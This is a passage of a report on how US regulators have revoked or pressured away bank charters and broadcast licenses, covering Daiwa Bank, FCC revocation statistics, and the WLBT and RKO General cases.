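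The Comptroller instead issued a cease-and-desist order, imposed a $450 million fine and restricted the bank's growth (OCC 2024). It was only the second time that US regulators had capped a US bank's assets over violations, according to American Banker's *Warren slams DOJ for side-stepping tougher action against TD*. Like the NRC's long shutdowns, a growth cap gives the owner a reason to fix the problems, but it is much milder because the bank can keep earning money from its existing customers.

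The plea agreement bound only the prosecutors, so the FDIC could still have tried to end TD's deposit insurance because the bank had broken the law, but it began no involuntary terminations that year. Chopra's draft policy would have required the FDIC to open a case whenever a bank's conviction was related to money laundering, even if the charge was conspiracy. In *Statement of CFPB Director Rohit Chopra, Member, FDIC Board of Directors*, he said existing plea deals were "designed to technically sidestep" the 1992 law. He also noted that a case could end in something milder than termination, such as a ban on new insured accounts.

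### Daiwa Bank

Regulators have gone much further at least once. On September 18, 1995, Daiwa Bank of Osaka reported that it had lost more than $1 billion through bond trading at its New York branch. The losses had built up over 12 years.

In her Senate testimony, *Daiwa Bank and the Supervision of Foreign Banks*, FDIC chairman Helfer (1995) said that Daiwa's senior managers had known about the losses since July 24 and had ordered staff to hide them from US authorities. The branch's managers had also deceived bank examiners in 1992 and 1993. They told the Federal Reserve in writing that they had separated trading from the custody of securities, a basic safeguard against fraud, when they had not.

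On November 1, about six weeks after Daiwa reported the loss, federal and state regulators ordered it to end its US banking business by February 2, and Daiwa consented. American Banker's *Regulators Order Daiwa to Close U.S. Operations* reported that prosecutors had also brought a 24-count indictment and that the US Attorney indicated the penalties could exceed $1 billion. In January Daiwa agreed to sell its US assets to Sumitomo Bank, another Japanese bank, according to Inter Press Service (1996).

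Daiwa's four US banking offices had about $14 billion in assets, according to American Banker's *Daiwa Bank Ltd.'s U.S. Banking Operation*. But most of the business consisted of branches and other offices of a foreign bank, which are easier to close than a US bank of the same size.

A branch is part of its parent company, so when a branch closes, the parent still exists and owes the depositors their money. Regulators can therefore expel a foreign bank from the country without destroying it. Few American households would have had to find a new bank when Daiwa's branches closed, because the branches had no federal deposit insurance and some hardly depended on local savers. The Chicago branch, for example, had about $2 billion in assets but only $24 million in deposits.

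Daiwa Bank Trust Company, a subsidiary in New York, is the more revealing part of the case. It was a separate, state-chartered US bank with $1.1 billion in assets and FDIC insurance, and it was solvent and well capitalized. It had hidden an earlier $97 million trading loss with its parent's help, but the parent had absorbed the loss, so the insurance fund was in no danger.

New York ended its operations anyway, and the FDIC ended its insurance. Helfer explained that the FDIC could not rely on any promise by the company to correct its practices. So regulators will sometimes close a healthy US bank because they no longer trust its managers.

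The closure did little damage to customers. The company had only about $134 million in insured deposits, and the FDIC's order *In the Matter of Daiwa Bank Trust Co* (1995) kept existing deposits insured for six more months. The company could also sell its business to another bank instead of paying off its depositors. The case counts as an exit under pressure because the owner, Daiwa, agreed to these terms, though it had little choice.

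State regulators were essential to the expulsion. Only New York could end the trust company's operations under its state charter, and agencies in New York, California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Florida and Georgia joined the Federal Reserve's order against the branches and offices. In 2012, New York also threatened the British bank Standard Chartered with revocation, but settled the case instead.

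TD and Rabobank may have kept their charters while Daiwa had to leave the United States because TD and Rabobank served the public through US-chartered banks. Most of Daiwa's business was in uninsured offices that regulators could close without leaving many Americans in need of a new bank. Lying to regulators doesn't explain the difference on its own. Daiwa lied and TD cooperated at least partly, but Rabobank also concealed information from its regulator and pleaded guilty to obstruction. Foreign ownership doesn't explain it either, since all three banks had foreign parents.

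## The record at the Federal Communications Commission

The FCC seems to have taken away far more licenses for misconduct than the NRC or the Comptroller. From 1934 to 1979 it revoked 31 commercial broadcast licenses and refused to renew another 77, according to *Selected FCC Regulatory Policies* (1979), a report by GAO (then called the General Accounting Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is 108 licenses in about 45 years, or two to three a year.

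GAO did not separate stations that had already gone off the air, so 108 is an upper limit on formal losses among commercial stations. The count excludes noncommercial stations and owners who sold or surrendered under pressure.

### How often stations lost their licenses

By February 1979 there were 9,449 licensed stations, and the FCC was reviewing about 3,000 renewal applications a year. GAO also counted the penalties the FCC imposed in fiscal years 1975 to 1977.

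| Penalty | Number |
|---|---|
| Fine | 360 |
| Short renewal | 36 |
| Nonrenewal | 23 |
| Revocation | 2 |
| Total | 421 |

The FCC took away 25 licenses in three years, about 0.3% of all stations, or 0.1% a year. Even so, the average of about eight licenses a year was roughly three times the average since 1934, though there were also many more stations by the 1970s.

Stations were much more likely to lose their licenses after a serious violation. In the 61 cases in which the FCC did more than impose a fine, 25 stations (41%) lost their licenses. Those losses were only 6% of all 421 penalties, but that total includes many fines for trivial things, such as $250 for a badly calibrated meter.

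That figure is imperfect because it relies on the FCC's own view of which cases were serious and because one owner can account for several licenses. Bittner (1982), in *Broadcast Law and Regulation*, describes, for example, how the FCC took away the licenses of a state's educational television commission for neglecting black viewers. Still, the FCC of the 1970s was clearly willing to use its power over licenses against some violators.

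To remove an owner, the FCC usually waited for the license to expire. It had to prove its case against the owner in a revocation, whereas in a renewal the owner normally had to prove that it deserved to keep the license. Licenses lasted only three years, so the FCC never had to wait long for the easier case. The NRC gets a renewal case for a given license only once in several decades, and the Comptroller never gets one, because a national bank's charter has no term. This could explain much of the difference between the three agencies.

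Even so, station buyers don't seem to have worried much about renewal. According to GAO, supporters of longer license terms pointed out that buyers paid far more than a station's equipment was worth because they were confident of keeping the license.

### Who lost a license, and why

Most of the well-documented cases involve small radio stations. The trade magazine *Broadcasting* (1950) reported that the FCC revoked the license of KPAB in Laredo, Texas, because the owner had let other people take control. The FCC also revoked the license of WSIB, an AM station in Beaufort, South Carolina. The owner appealed to a federal court, where Judge Leventhal wrote the opinion, and the Supreme Court declined to take the case in 1980. According to Judge Bazelon in *Cosmopolitan Broadcasting Corporation*, the FCC refused to renew the license of WHBI, an FM station, because it had committed numerous technical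 violations and its owner had largely stopped supervising it.

This does not prove that the FCC was more lenient toward television, because radio stations made up 91% of commercial stations in 1979 and would have been most of the stations that lost their licenses even if the FCC had picked at random. But small owners were probably less able to fight for their licenses. GAO cited 1975 press reports that put the cost of defending a license at between $100,000 and $1.5 million. A big-city television station could easily pay that, but it might have been more than a small AM station was worth.

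Owners put their licenses at greatest risk by lying to the FCC. Bittner reports that Mark Fowler, a broadcast lawyer who later became the agency's chairman, warned station managers that an owner caught lying to investigators would "invariably lose his license". The FCC had good reason to care about honesty because it depended heavily on what owners wrote in their applications. In fiscal year 1978, it had only 399 staff positions for all its broadcast work, or about one for every 24 stations.

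Other common reasons for losing a license were hidden transfers of control, as at KPAB, and fraud, especially sending false bills for advertising. Neither led automatically to the loss of a license. Bittner lists fraudulent billing among the typical reasons for a $10,000 fine and for a short renewal.

Ordinary rule violations were far too common to justify taking away a license on their own. In 1969 an FCC official, Robert Rawson, said that transmitter logs showed something wrong at 25% to 30% of the stations applying for renewal. His account is in *Issues in Regulation*, a collection from the Broadcast Education Association.

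Bad programming also posed little risk to a license. Stations had to tell the FCC what kinds of programs they planned to broadcast, but no station had ever lost its license solely for breaking those promises, according to Lawrence Lichty's essay in the same collection. Lichty relied on a study by John Abel, Charles Clift and Frederick Weiss of revocations and nonrenewals from 1934 to 1969. Broken promises did lead to short renewals, a milder penalty. They were one of the three main reasons for the 156 short renewals that Maurice Shelby studied, along with poor supervision by owners and repeated rule violations. Bittner reports that about 72% of those renewals were for one year.

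In 1970 the FCC refused to renew the license of WXUR, a religious station in Media, Pennsylvania, partly because it had broken the fairness doctrine, which required stations to air opposing views on controversial issues. The owners had also misrepresented their plans when they acquired the station, and the Office of Telecommunications Policy (1973), a White House office, thought this was the part of the case to emphasize.

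For large stations, the available penalties were either very small or enormous. According to Broadcasting (1970), the commissioners had long thought the $10,000 maximum fine too light for major television stations whose offenses fell just short of justifying revocation. Rather than revoke more licenses, they planned to ask Congress to raise the maximum fine to around $250,000.

### News distortion and the Star Stations case

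The FCC also has a policy against deliberately distorting the news. In *The FCC's broadcast news distortion rules*, Raphael (2001) analyzed the agency's decisions and called the policy "largely symbolic" because the FCC demanded so much evidence from people who complained. Between 1969 and 1999, distortion contributed to the loss of licenses in three cases and to short renewals in two. The stations in all five cases had also committed other violations. These counts come from Suhr's *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*, an opinion piece by a lawyer who wants the FCC to take distortion more seriously.

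The most striking of the five is the Star Stations case. Don Burden, who owned a group of radio stations, ordered staff to give Senator Vance Hartke frequent favorable mentions during the 1964 campaign. In 1966, to help Mark Hatfield win a Senate seat, he told staff to run only positive stories about Hatfield and only negative ones about his opponent, Robert Duncan. The FCC found that Hatfield received nearly twice as many news stories as Duncan over one period. In 1975 it took away Burden's licenses.

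Suhr argues that Burden lost the licenses because of the slanted news, since the stations had not broadcast anything false. But the FCC also relied on other misconduct, so it might have reached the same decision without the slanted news. Raphael's counts make that more plausible, because no station in those 30 years lost its license for distortion alone.

### Comparative hearings and WHDH

Until 1996, a station owner could lose a license without doing anything seriously wrong. When a license came up for renewal, anyone could apply for it, and the FCC then had to hold a comparative hearing to decide whether the incumbent or the rival would serve the public better.

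In practice, incumbents had a large advantage. In 1951, the FCC preferred the proven service of WBAL in Baltimore to a rival's promises. According to Robert Smith and Paul Prince's history of the WHDH case in the BEA collection, no challenger then unseated a reasonably good incumbent until 1969, when the FCC ruled against WHDH-TV in Boston.

WHDH belonged to the company that published the *Boston Herald Traveler*. The station won the right to use Channel 5 in 1957, but the award was soon questioned because the company's president, Robert Choate, had eaten lunch twice with the FCC's chairman while the case was open. A retired judge found too little evidence of improper influence. In 1960 the FCC decided that Choate's conduct weakened the application without disqualifying it, and let the station keep operating on temporary authority. In 1962 it gave WHDH a license for only four months and invited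 rivals to apply.

One of WHDH's rivals was Boston Broadcasters, a group of local business and professional people who owned no other media and promised 40 hours of local programs a week. In 1966 the FCC's hearing examiner recommended WHDH anyway, because it had a good record and its rivals had only promises.

The commissioners overruled the examiner in January 1969 by three votes to one, with three members not taking part. They expected average service from any station, so they gave an incumbent no credit for an average record. WHDH's record was average, so they favored the rival, which had no other media interests and whose owners would help run the station.

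Robert E. Lee, the dissenting commissioner, objected that a newcomer could design a "blue sky" proposal to win on every point, while an incumbent had to defend everything it had done. The objection is serious because, under the majority's approach, a competent owner could lose a very valuable business to someone who had never run a station. Every newspaper company with a television license had reason to worry.

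WHDH fought on for three years. The appeals court upheld the FCC, the Supreme Court declined to intervene, and the station went off the air on March 19, 1972. Dean Burch, by then the FCC's chairman, went along with the final order but called the outcome an "unconscionable injustice".

According to Smith and Prince, the license was worth about $50 million. The company's newspapers had depended on the station's income. They closed that June, and a competitor bought them for $8 million.

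Viewers did much better than the newspapers' staff and readers. WHDH refused to sell its equipment to Boston Broadcasters, so the new licensee built its own studios and started broadcasting the day WHDH stopped. Its station, WCVB, broadcast more than 40 hours of local programs a week. The comparative hearing had given the FCC a replacement that was ready to take over, which other regulators usually lack when they consider revocation.

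WHDH counts as a formal loss because the station was on the air and had viewers. The FCC later insisted that WHDH had never been a regular licensee and that its case was unique. If so, the case is weak evidence about ordinary renewals. The FCC's account may be partly true, but the agency gave it only after broadcasters had reacted with alarm.

### How Congress and the industry responded

Senator John Pastore introduced a bill that would have let the FCC consider rivals only after finding the incumbent unfit for renewal. Citizen groups attacked the bill as a way to keep black applicants out of broadcasting, and it never came to a vote.

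Burch offered a milder alternative. An incumbent would win the comparative hearing if it could show that its programs had been substantially attuned to local needs, which would have undone the WHDH precedent (Broadcasting, 1969). The FCC adopted this policy in January 1970, but a federal appeals court struck it down in June 1971 because it denied rivals the full hearing that the Communications Act required. The National Association of Broadcasters then drafted a bill containing essentially the same policy (Broadcasting, 1971).

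The Nixon administration's 1973 bill would have extended licenses to five years and ended automatic comparative hearings, according to the Office of Telecommunications Policy. In 1979 GAO recommended abolishing comparative hearings, but it also wanted the FCC to inspect randomly chosen stations and let members of the public petition for revocation at any time. GAO's plan would have protected good owners from rivals for their licenses without relaxing oversight of bad owners.

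Incumbents usually won the hearings that did take place. In 1968 a rival applied for the license of WQAD, a television station in Moline, Illinois. The FCC found that WQAD had not kept all its programming promises but renewed the license in 1971 because the station's local programs were good enough to make up for that. WHDH and RKO General were the famous exceptions.

### The renewal test since 1996

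The Telecommunications Act of 1996 finally abolished comparative hearings for renewals. The test that replaced them, in 47 U.S.C. 309(k), requires the FCC to renew a station's license if three things are true of the term that is ending:

- The station has served the public interest.
- The owner has committed no serious violations of the Communications Act or the FCC's rules.
- Any other violations do not add up to a pattern of abuse.

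A station that fails the test can still keep its license. The FCC may renew it with conditions or for a shorter term. It may deny renewal only after offering a hearing and finding that no mitigating factors justify a lesser sanction. It cannot consider whether someone else would do a better job. Rivals can apply only after the FCC has denied the renewal, much as Pastore had proposed.

The law made nonrenewal less likely. It removed the risk of losing to a better applicant, required the FCC to consider lesser sanctions first, and allowed terms of up to eight years, so renewals came up less often. It also meant that no competing applicant was waiting to take over. If the FCC refuses to renew a station's license today, the frequency may go unused until the agency has chosen a new licensee.

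The FCC also applies the test to each station separately, which helps companies that own many of them. In 2017 Entercom surrendered the license of KDND, a Sacramento radio station, rather than go through a hearing that could have ended in its loss. An opponent then challenged the renewal of the company's other Sacramento stations, but the FCC said the conduct at KDND should not affect them (Venta, 2019, *FCC Report 7/14*). Entercom lost only one station, unlike Burden, who had lost a whole group.

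### Recent cases

Some recent FCC revocation cases were attempts to collect unpaid fees. In 2017 the agency revoked the license of WPNC-FM in Plymouth, North Carolina, for nonpayment, then quickly restored it. In July 2019 it began revocation proceedings again because the owner owed $11,560. It began a similar case against WSRA in Albany, Georgia, over $13,804, and gave both owners 60 days to pay or explain why they shouldn't have to, according to Venta. Under the counting rule, a license lost this way is an administrative cancellation.

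WQZS in Meyersdale, Pennsylvania, is a clear case of a station formally losing its license. In 2020 its owner, Roger Wahl, pleaded guilty to a felony and several lesser crimes after using a fake dating profile to try to get strangers to rape a woman. FCC staff revoked the license in April 2023, and the commissioners upheld the decision a year later. They decided that Wahl's crimes far outweighed his fairly good record of following FCC rules. Venta (2024) reported in *FCC Report 4/7* that Wahl took the station off the air immediately.

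The FCC explained that because Wahl both owned and ran WQZS, "his character determines whether the license should be revoked". That reasoning is hard to apply to a large company, which can dismiss the person responsible. The FCC has accepted this solution before. When a founder of Boston Broadcasters was accused of illegal stock dealing in the early 1970s, the agency let the company's station, WCVB, go on the air but told the founder to stay out of its management.

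Other owners give up their licenses before the FCC decides. In 2023 it ordered a revocation hearing for a group of low-power television stations. Antonio Guel, a Mexican citizen who could not legally hold the licenses, had assigned them to his niece but continued to run the stations. She waived her right to a hearing and turned in the licenses, according to Venta, so these surrenders count as exits under pressure.

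Far more licenses disappear for business reasons than because the FCC takes them away. The number of AM stations fell by 102 between December 2023 and December 2025, to 4,342, according to Venta's station totals. That drop is almost as large as the number of commercial licenses the FCC took away from 1934 to 1979.

The FCC has become more forgiving of some offenses that once put a license at risk. In April 2026 it agreed to renew the license of WABG, an AM station in Mississippi. Bennie Wells had taken full control of the station in 2015 without the required approval. The company had also failed to file several ownership reports and falsely certified in its renewal application that it had met its filing obligations. The FCC found no pattern of abuse and settled for a compliance plan and a $1,000 penalty, which it had reduced because the company could not afford more, according to The Desk's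 *FCC renews AM radio station license, despite multiple rules violations*.

In 1950 KPAB lost its license over an unauthorized transfer of control. Fowler's warning about lying would have applied to WABG's false certifications. The FCC may have been lenient because Wells was already a part owner and would probably have received approval for the transfer if the company had applied, whereas Guel could never have received it.

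## The WLBT and RKO General cases

Most of the owners that lost broadcast licenses ran small radio stations, but two of the FCC's longest cases involved much larger businesses. WLBT was one of only two television stations in Jackson, Mississippi. RKO General, a national chain, held 16 radio and television licenses in 1980, most of them in the country's largest cities. Both owners eventually had to give up their stations, but on very different terms.

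### The complaints about WLBT

Lamar Life Broadcasting, which owned WLBT, used the station to support racial segregation in an area where almost 45% of the population was black. The general manager, Fred Beard, belonged to the Citizens' Council, a segregationist group, and the station let the group run a bookstore in its lobby.

Viewers first complained to the FCC about WLBT in 1955, according to *Office of Communication of United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1966), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears broadcast license appeals. They accused the station of cutting off a network program about race relations during an appearance by Thurgood Marshall, the chief lawyer of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), and putting up a sign that read "Sorry, Cable Trouble". In 1957 WLBT broadcast local officials' views on the school desegregation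 crisis in Little Rock and refused to give the NAACP time to reply.

The FCC did little about either complaint. In 1959 it told the NAACP that a station was free to drop a network program, but that falsely blaming cable trouble would have been wrong, according to the FCC's *In re Application of Lamar Life Broadcasting Co* (1968). It delayed WLBT's 1958 renewal application but eventually granted the usual three years because it considered the station's violations isolated.

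More complaints followed in the fall of 1962, during the unrest over James Meredith's admission to the University of Mississippi as its first black student. Beard had argued on the air against admitting Meredith. The FCC investigated several Mississippi stations and asked them in 1963 to account for their programs on race. It was still considering WLBT's answers when Lamar applied for another three-year term on March 3, 1964.

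That same week, the United Church of Christ, a Protestant denomination with many members in the area, collected its own evidence by monitoring WLBT's programs from March 1 to March 7. It found black participants in only two of the station's local programs. On April 15 the church's Office of Communication, led by the Reverend Everett Parker, petitioned the FCC to deny the renewal. Two Mississippi civil rights leaders, Aaron Henry and Robert L. T. Smith, joined the petition.

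In May 1965 the FCC dismissed the petition because the petitioners had no more at stake than any other member of the public. But it considered their allegations and, because of them, renewed the license for only one year. During that year WLBT had to follow the fairness doctrine strictly, consult civil rights leaders about its programs and immediately stop discriminating.

The FCC renewed the license because it thought a properly run station could help Jackson as the city entered a critical period in race relations. That was a strange reason to leave the station with Lamar, since the case was about Lamar's failure to run it properly. Two commissioners, including the chairman, wanted a hearing first.

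### The 1966 ruling

The church appealed. Until then, courts had let outsiders contest a broadcast license only if they stood to lose money or faced interference with their own signals. In March 1966 the appeals court ruled that the FCC had to let responsible representatives of the audience take part too. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote the opinion.

Burger pointed out that the old rule, oddly, let an electronics manufacturer contest a station's license because it competed with the station's owner in selling appliances, but didn't let the station's viewers contest it. Viewers also had far more money invested in television than broadcasters did. An NBC executive estimated that Americans had spent $40 billion on it, perhaps 20 times as much as the broadcasters.

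A more practical argument was that the FCC, by its own admission, could not monitor thousands of stations. Viewers already knew what a station had broadcast, and sometimes nobody else had a reason to object. Rival stations might prefer a weak competitor, or hope that other stations would not object to their own renewals. Burger thought the FCC might well have renewed WLBT's license routinely if the church had not intervened.

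The FCC feared that a "host of parties" would clog its hearings. The D.C. Circuit replied that the cost of taking part would limit the number of groups, and that the FCC could make rules about which ones to admit. The court was right in WLBT's case, at least, because no other group joined the hearing that followed.

The court also rejected the one-year renewal. The FCC had argued that it didn't need a hearing because it accepted the church's allegations. But Burger reasoned that if the allegations were true, the FCC could not lawfully find that renewal served the public interest. He likened renewing the license of a station that denied any wrongdoing to putting a wolf in charge of sheep and trusting it to reform.

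As for Jackson's need for a good station, Burger suggested two options that the FCC had not considered. The city might be better off with one television station than two for a while, or the FCC could look for a temporary operator, who might take over the channel with little or no interruption.

### The second renewal and the 1969 ruling

The FCC held its hearing in Jackson in May 1967. A renewal applicant usually bears the burden of proof, but the FCC required the church to prove that WLBT had failed to air conflicting views and had denied significant local groups the use of its facilities. This gave Lamar a large advantage. For example, nobody could establish ten years later what local officials had said in the Little Rock program, so the FCC found no violation there.

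The hearing examiner, Jay Kyle, recommended a full three-year renewal. The commissioners agreed on June 27, 1968, with two dissenting. The majority gave the church's monitoring study little weight and said it could not show whether WLBT was serving its black viewers. They considered only one violation proven. In September 1962, WLBT ran a series of paid announcements in which the Citizens' Council blamed communists for racial agitation, and it did not air the opposing view. The FCC treated this as an isolated mistake.

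Since the petition, Lamar had also fired Beard and hired some black announcers. The FCC gave it credit for new black religious programs and for including black teenagers in a local youth show. Under the FCC's precedents, an owner could not use later good behavior to offset proven misconduct. The commissioners found that the church had not met its burden of proving serious misconduct. That finding weakened the case against Lamar and also led them to decide that these precedents did not apply.

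The church appealed again, to the same three judges. Burger accused the examiner, Kyle, of a "curious neutrality-in-favor-of-the-licensee" in the D.C. Circuit's *Office of Communication of the United Church of Christ v. FCC* (1969). One witness had testified that the picture vanished just as a network program showed a sit-in at a Woolworth's lunch counter in Jackson. When the witness called the station, the man who answered agreed that it had cut the program because of the sit-in. Kyle struck the man's answer as hearsay and later wrote that there was "not one iota of evidence" for the allegation.

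Lamar's lawyers also pressed the church's analyst on whether a newscaster had been reading wire-service copy, which the station was in a much better position to know. Kyle dismissed the monitoring study as worthless. Burger found this hard to understand, because the FCC often complained that it could not monitor stations and the church had done so at no public expense.

The court called the FCC's handling of the case "beyond repair" and saw no point in asking it to try again. On June 20, 1969, it threw out the renewal and ordered the FCC to invite new applications for the license.

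The court let Lamar compete for the license on equal terms with everyone else, rather than declaring it unfit, because the FCC was at least as much to blame for the botched hearing. The FCC objected that only it could deny a renewal, and that by law Lamar's license stayed in force until it did. Two of the judges replied that Congress had probably not meant to let an owner keep a license indefinitely just because the FCC could not conduct a proper hearing.

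WLBT counts as a formal license loss because Lamar was running the station when it lost its renewal. But the FCC had voted twice to let Lamar keep the license, so crediting the agency with the loss would make it look stricter than it was.

### New owners for WLBT

Lamar kept fighting until 1971. On June 14 that year, Communications Improvement, Inc., a racially integrated nonprofit, took over as interim operator. It kept the call letters, the NBC affiliation and most of the staff, and it gave revenue to charities. The station never left the air. Its new managers included some of the first black television executives in the South, and in 1976 the station won a Peabody Award, a major broadcasting prize, for a program on Mississippi politics.

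Five groups competed for the permanent license, and the hearings lasted through most of the 1970s. Eventually the five decided they had nothing to gain from further hearings and merged into one company, TV-3, Inc., controlled by black shareholders. The FCC gave TV-3 the license in late 1979, more than 15 years after the church's petition, and the company took over the station on January 9, 1980.

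The FCC spent more than half of those 15 years choosing a successor after Lamar had left, so that part of the delay did not protect Lamar. It was also fairly harmless to viewers, because having an interim operator let the FCC remove Lamar before deciding who should replace it.

### The first challenges to RKO

RKO General, a subsidiary of the General Tire & Rubber Company, applied in 1965 to renew its license for KHJ-TV in Los Angeles. Fidelity Television, a local group, applied for the same license, so the FCC held a comparative hearing.

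Fidelity first complained about RKO's programs and later made the more serious charge that General Tire often bought goods from other companies on the understanding that they would buy advertising time on RKO stations. The Justice Department sued General Tire and RKO over such deals in 1967, and the companies settled in 1970.

The FCC's hearing examiner ruled against RKO in 1969, but the FCC rejected the examiner's conclusions in 1973 and renewed the license. Fidelity appealed and lost in *Fidelity Television, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1975), where the judges described it as a "nothing" applicant that had itself been less than candid.

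However, the FCC made the Los Angeles renewal conditional on a case in Boston. By 1969 other groups had applied for the license of RKO's station there, WNAC-TV, and the FCC wanted to see what evidence about the advertising deals would emerge. In 1974 the FCC tied the renewal of WOR-TV in New York to the Boston case as well. That June an administrative law judge, the official who hears evidence for an agency, recommended that RKO keep the Boston license despite the deals. After nine years of litigation, RKO seemed likely to keep all three stations.

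### General Tire's misconduct and RKO's silence

In December 1975, Community Broadcasting of Boston, one of the groups competing for WNAC-TV, asked the FCC to reopen the case. It filed 640 pages of exhibits and accused General Tire of bribing foreign officials, keeping secret accounts and misusing foreign companies' funds. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was already asking General Tire about its overseas business.

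RKO told the FCC in January 1976 that the charges had "no factual or legal foundation", according to the D.C. Circuit's *RKO General, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1981). The SEC opened a formal investigation in February. At a meeting that month, a General Tire vice president advised an SEC official not to hold his breath for more documents because "you'll turn blue".

General Tire told its shareholders in February about the SEC's preliminary findings. RKO did not tell the FCC until May 14, four days after a court entered General Tire's settlement with the SEC. The settlement required General Tire to investigate itself, and in July 1977 the company published a report in which it admitted to bribery and fraud abroad and to secret cash funds for political contributions in the United States. It also found that RKO's records of trading airtime for goods and services were unreliable,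 which had made some of RKO's financial reports to the FCC inaccurate.

General Tire also tried to get RKO out of the case by proposing to distribute RKO's stock to General Tire's 45,000 shareholders, but the FCC refused in May 1977. The agency's policy since at least 1962 had been that an owner could not break the rules and then, when challenged, "simply sell his station at a profit or without a loss".

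In 1978 Community merged with another applicant to form New England Television. RKO agreed to sell WNAC-TV to the new company, but only if the FCC found RKO fit to hold a license. The buyers were a local group that included black residents of Boston, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *US steps up effort to strip RKO General of TV stations*. The deal gave RKO's main accusers a good reason to want the FCC to clear RKO. The court later suggested that maneuvering among the applicants might partly explain why the FCC took until June 1979 to act on Community's request.

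On June 6, 1980, the FCC refused to renew RKO General's licenses in Boston, Los Angeles and New York. Commissioner Robert E. Lee dissented, as he had in the WHDH case. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the stations were unlikely to go off the air, because other operators could take over the licenses temporarily.

In November the FCC also ordered a hearing on RKO's 13 other stations, but put it on hold until the courts had ruled on the first three.

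### What the appeals court upheld in 1981

The FCC gave four reasons for its decision. In December 1981 the appeals court, in an opinion by Judge Abner Mikva, upheld only one of them.

| The FCC's reason | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| RKO benefited from General Tire's advertising deals | Rejected. The deals took place in the early 1960s, when the law was unclear, and in 1973 the FCC had excused essentially the same conduct. |
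| RKO knowingly filed false financial reports | Rejected. The reports were inaccurate, but the FCC had held no hearing on whether RKO knew that. |
| General Tire committed serious misconduct outside broadcasting | The FCC could count this against RKO, but by its own account it was not enough to disqualify the company. |
| RKO was not candid with the FCC | Upheld for Boston. |

The FCC's rules required applicants to report any important change in the facts within 30 days. RKO argued that its statements had been technically correct and that it had relied on its lawyers. The court replied that RKO's offense was omitting information, which the FCC depended on owners to provide.

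RKO's best argument was that it had never had a formal hearing on the charge of lacking candor. Even the FCC conceded that a hearing would probably have been necessary in a normal case. The court excused the omission because all the evidence was in documents that RKO itself had filed. Mikva compared the FCC to a judge who sees someone commit contempt in the courtroom and can punish it without a trial.

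The court set three conditions to keep the FCC from stretching this exception in later cases. The misconduct had to take place in front of the agency and be too blatant to deny, the owner had to know the agency's concerns, and the owner had to have a chance to defend itself. Mikva expected such cases to be rare.

RKO lost its Boston license because it had concealed facts in that case. It had not done so in the Los Angeles or New York cases, so it kept those licenses, at least for the time being. The court sent both cases back to the FCC so that each station could argue that it deserved different treatment, but added that the Boston finding might still be a good reason for RKO not to hold a license anywhere.

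The D.C. Circuit also criticized the FCC for being more lenient toward companies than toward individual owners. It cited the Star Stations case and said that much less misconduct would probably have disqualified RKO's owner if that owner had been one person. The FCC argued that a company can replace its managers, whereas a dishonest individual may not change. That argument is reasonable when a few employees are responsible for the misconduct, but it is weaker for General Tire, whose chief executive was personally subject to the SEC settlement and whose chairman also ran RKO.

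RKO asked the Supreme Court to hear the case and warned of a "broad and hazardous impact on broadcast regulation", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Court lets license removal stand at Boston TV outlet* (1982). The justices declined in April 1982. WNAC-TV signed off for the last time at 1 a.m. on May 22, and New England Television began broadcasting on the same channel that morning as WNEV-TV. RKO sold the new owner its studios and other property, but could not sell the license because it had lost it.

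### The move to New Jersey

RKO saved its New York television license with help from Congress. New Jersey had lacked a commercial VHF station (channels 2 to 13) since 1962, and Delaware had none either. In 1982 Congress provided that a commercial VHF station that moved to a state without one would have its license renewed automatically, "notwithstanding any other provision of law".

The provision did not mention RKO, but it suited the company well because WOR-TV could move across the Hudson River and keep most of its audience. On April 20, 1983, RKO officially moved the station to Secaucus, New Jersey. The FCC required WOR-TV to move its main studio there and cover more New Jersey news, but the station kept broadcasting New York Mets games and presenting itself as a New York station.

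The provision benefited New Jersey as well as RKO. But it required the FCC to renew the license regardless of RKO's record, less than three years after the agency had found the company unfit.

Meanwhile, the FCC took a harder line on RKO's other licenses, and in February 1983 it began accepting competing applications for them. General Tire reorganized the next year under a holding company called GenCorp, which put WOR-TV up for sale in early 1986. MCA, an entertainment company, outbid several others. The FCC approved the sale that November, and RKO had left New York television by the following spring.

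### The finding of unfitness and the sales

In August 1987 Edward Kuhlmann, an administrative law judge at the FCC, found RKO unfit to hold any broadcast license and ordered it to give up its remaining 14. He concluded that RKO had misled advertisers about its ratings, billed them fraudulently, filed false financial statements and repeatedly lied to the FCC about a destroyed audit report. He called it the worst case of dishonesty in the FCC's history.

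GenCorp said it had fired everyone responsible, and appealed. The FCC warned the company that it would almost certainly lose and advised it to sell its stations before that happened. GenCorp also needed cash from a sale, because it had just spent heavily on its own shares to fight off a hostile takeover.

RKO gave up its Los Angeles television station first, in 1988. Under an FCC-supervised settlement, RKO dropped its bid for renewal, and Fidelity received the license and transferred it to the Walt Disney Company. Disney paid $324 million for the station, of which RKO kept about two-thirds (roughly $216 million) and Fidelity received the rest. The FCC's general counsel, Diane Killory, said the settlement had the effect of finding RKO unfit and that the company now had to leave broadcasting.

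RKO sold its last station in 1991, 26 years after Fidelity's first challenge.

| Stations | RKO left | How | What RKO was paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNAC-TV, Boston | 1982 | FCC refused renewal | Studios and other property, without the license |
| WOR-TV, New York and Secaucus | 1987 | Sold to MCA | Station with a renewed license |
| KHJ-TV, Los Angeles | 1988 | Settlement with Fidelity and Disney | Station (about $216 million of the $324 million price) |
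| WOR and WRKS-FM, New York | 1989 | Sold to Buckley (WOR) and Summit (WRKS) | Stations |
| WRKO and WROR-FM, Boston | 1989 | Sold to Atlantic Ventures | Stations |
| KRTH AM and FM, Los Angeles | 1989 | Sold to Beasley | Stations |
| WGMS AM and FM, Washington | 1989 | Sold to Classical Acquisition Partnership | Stations |
| WFYR-FM, Chicago | 1989 | Sold | Station |
| WHBQ and WHBQ-TV, Memphis | 1990 | Sold to Adams | Stations |
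| WAXY-FM, Miami and Fort Lauderdale | 1990 | Sold | Station |
| KFRC, San Francisco | 1991 | Sold to Bedford | Station |

RKO formally lost one of its 16 licenses. Most or all of the other 15 count as exits under pressure. WOR-TV is the hardest to classify because Congress had protected its license, but RKO sold the station while the company's fitness to hold any license was still in question. Counting only formal losses would therefore miss almost all of RKO's departure from broadcasting.

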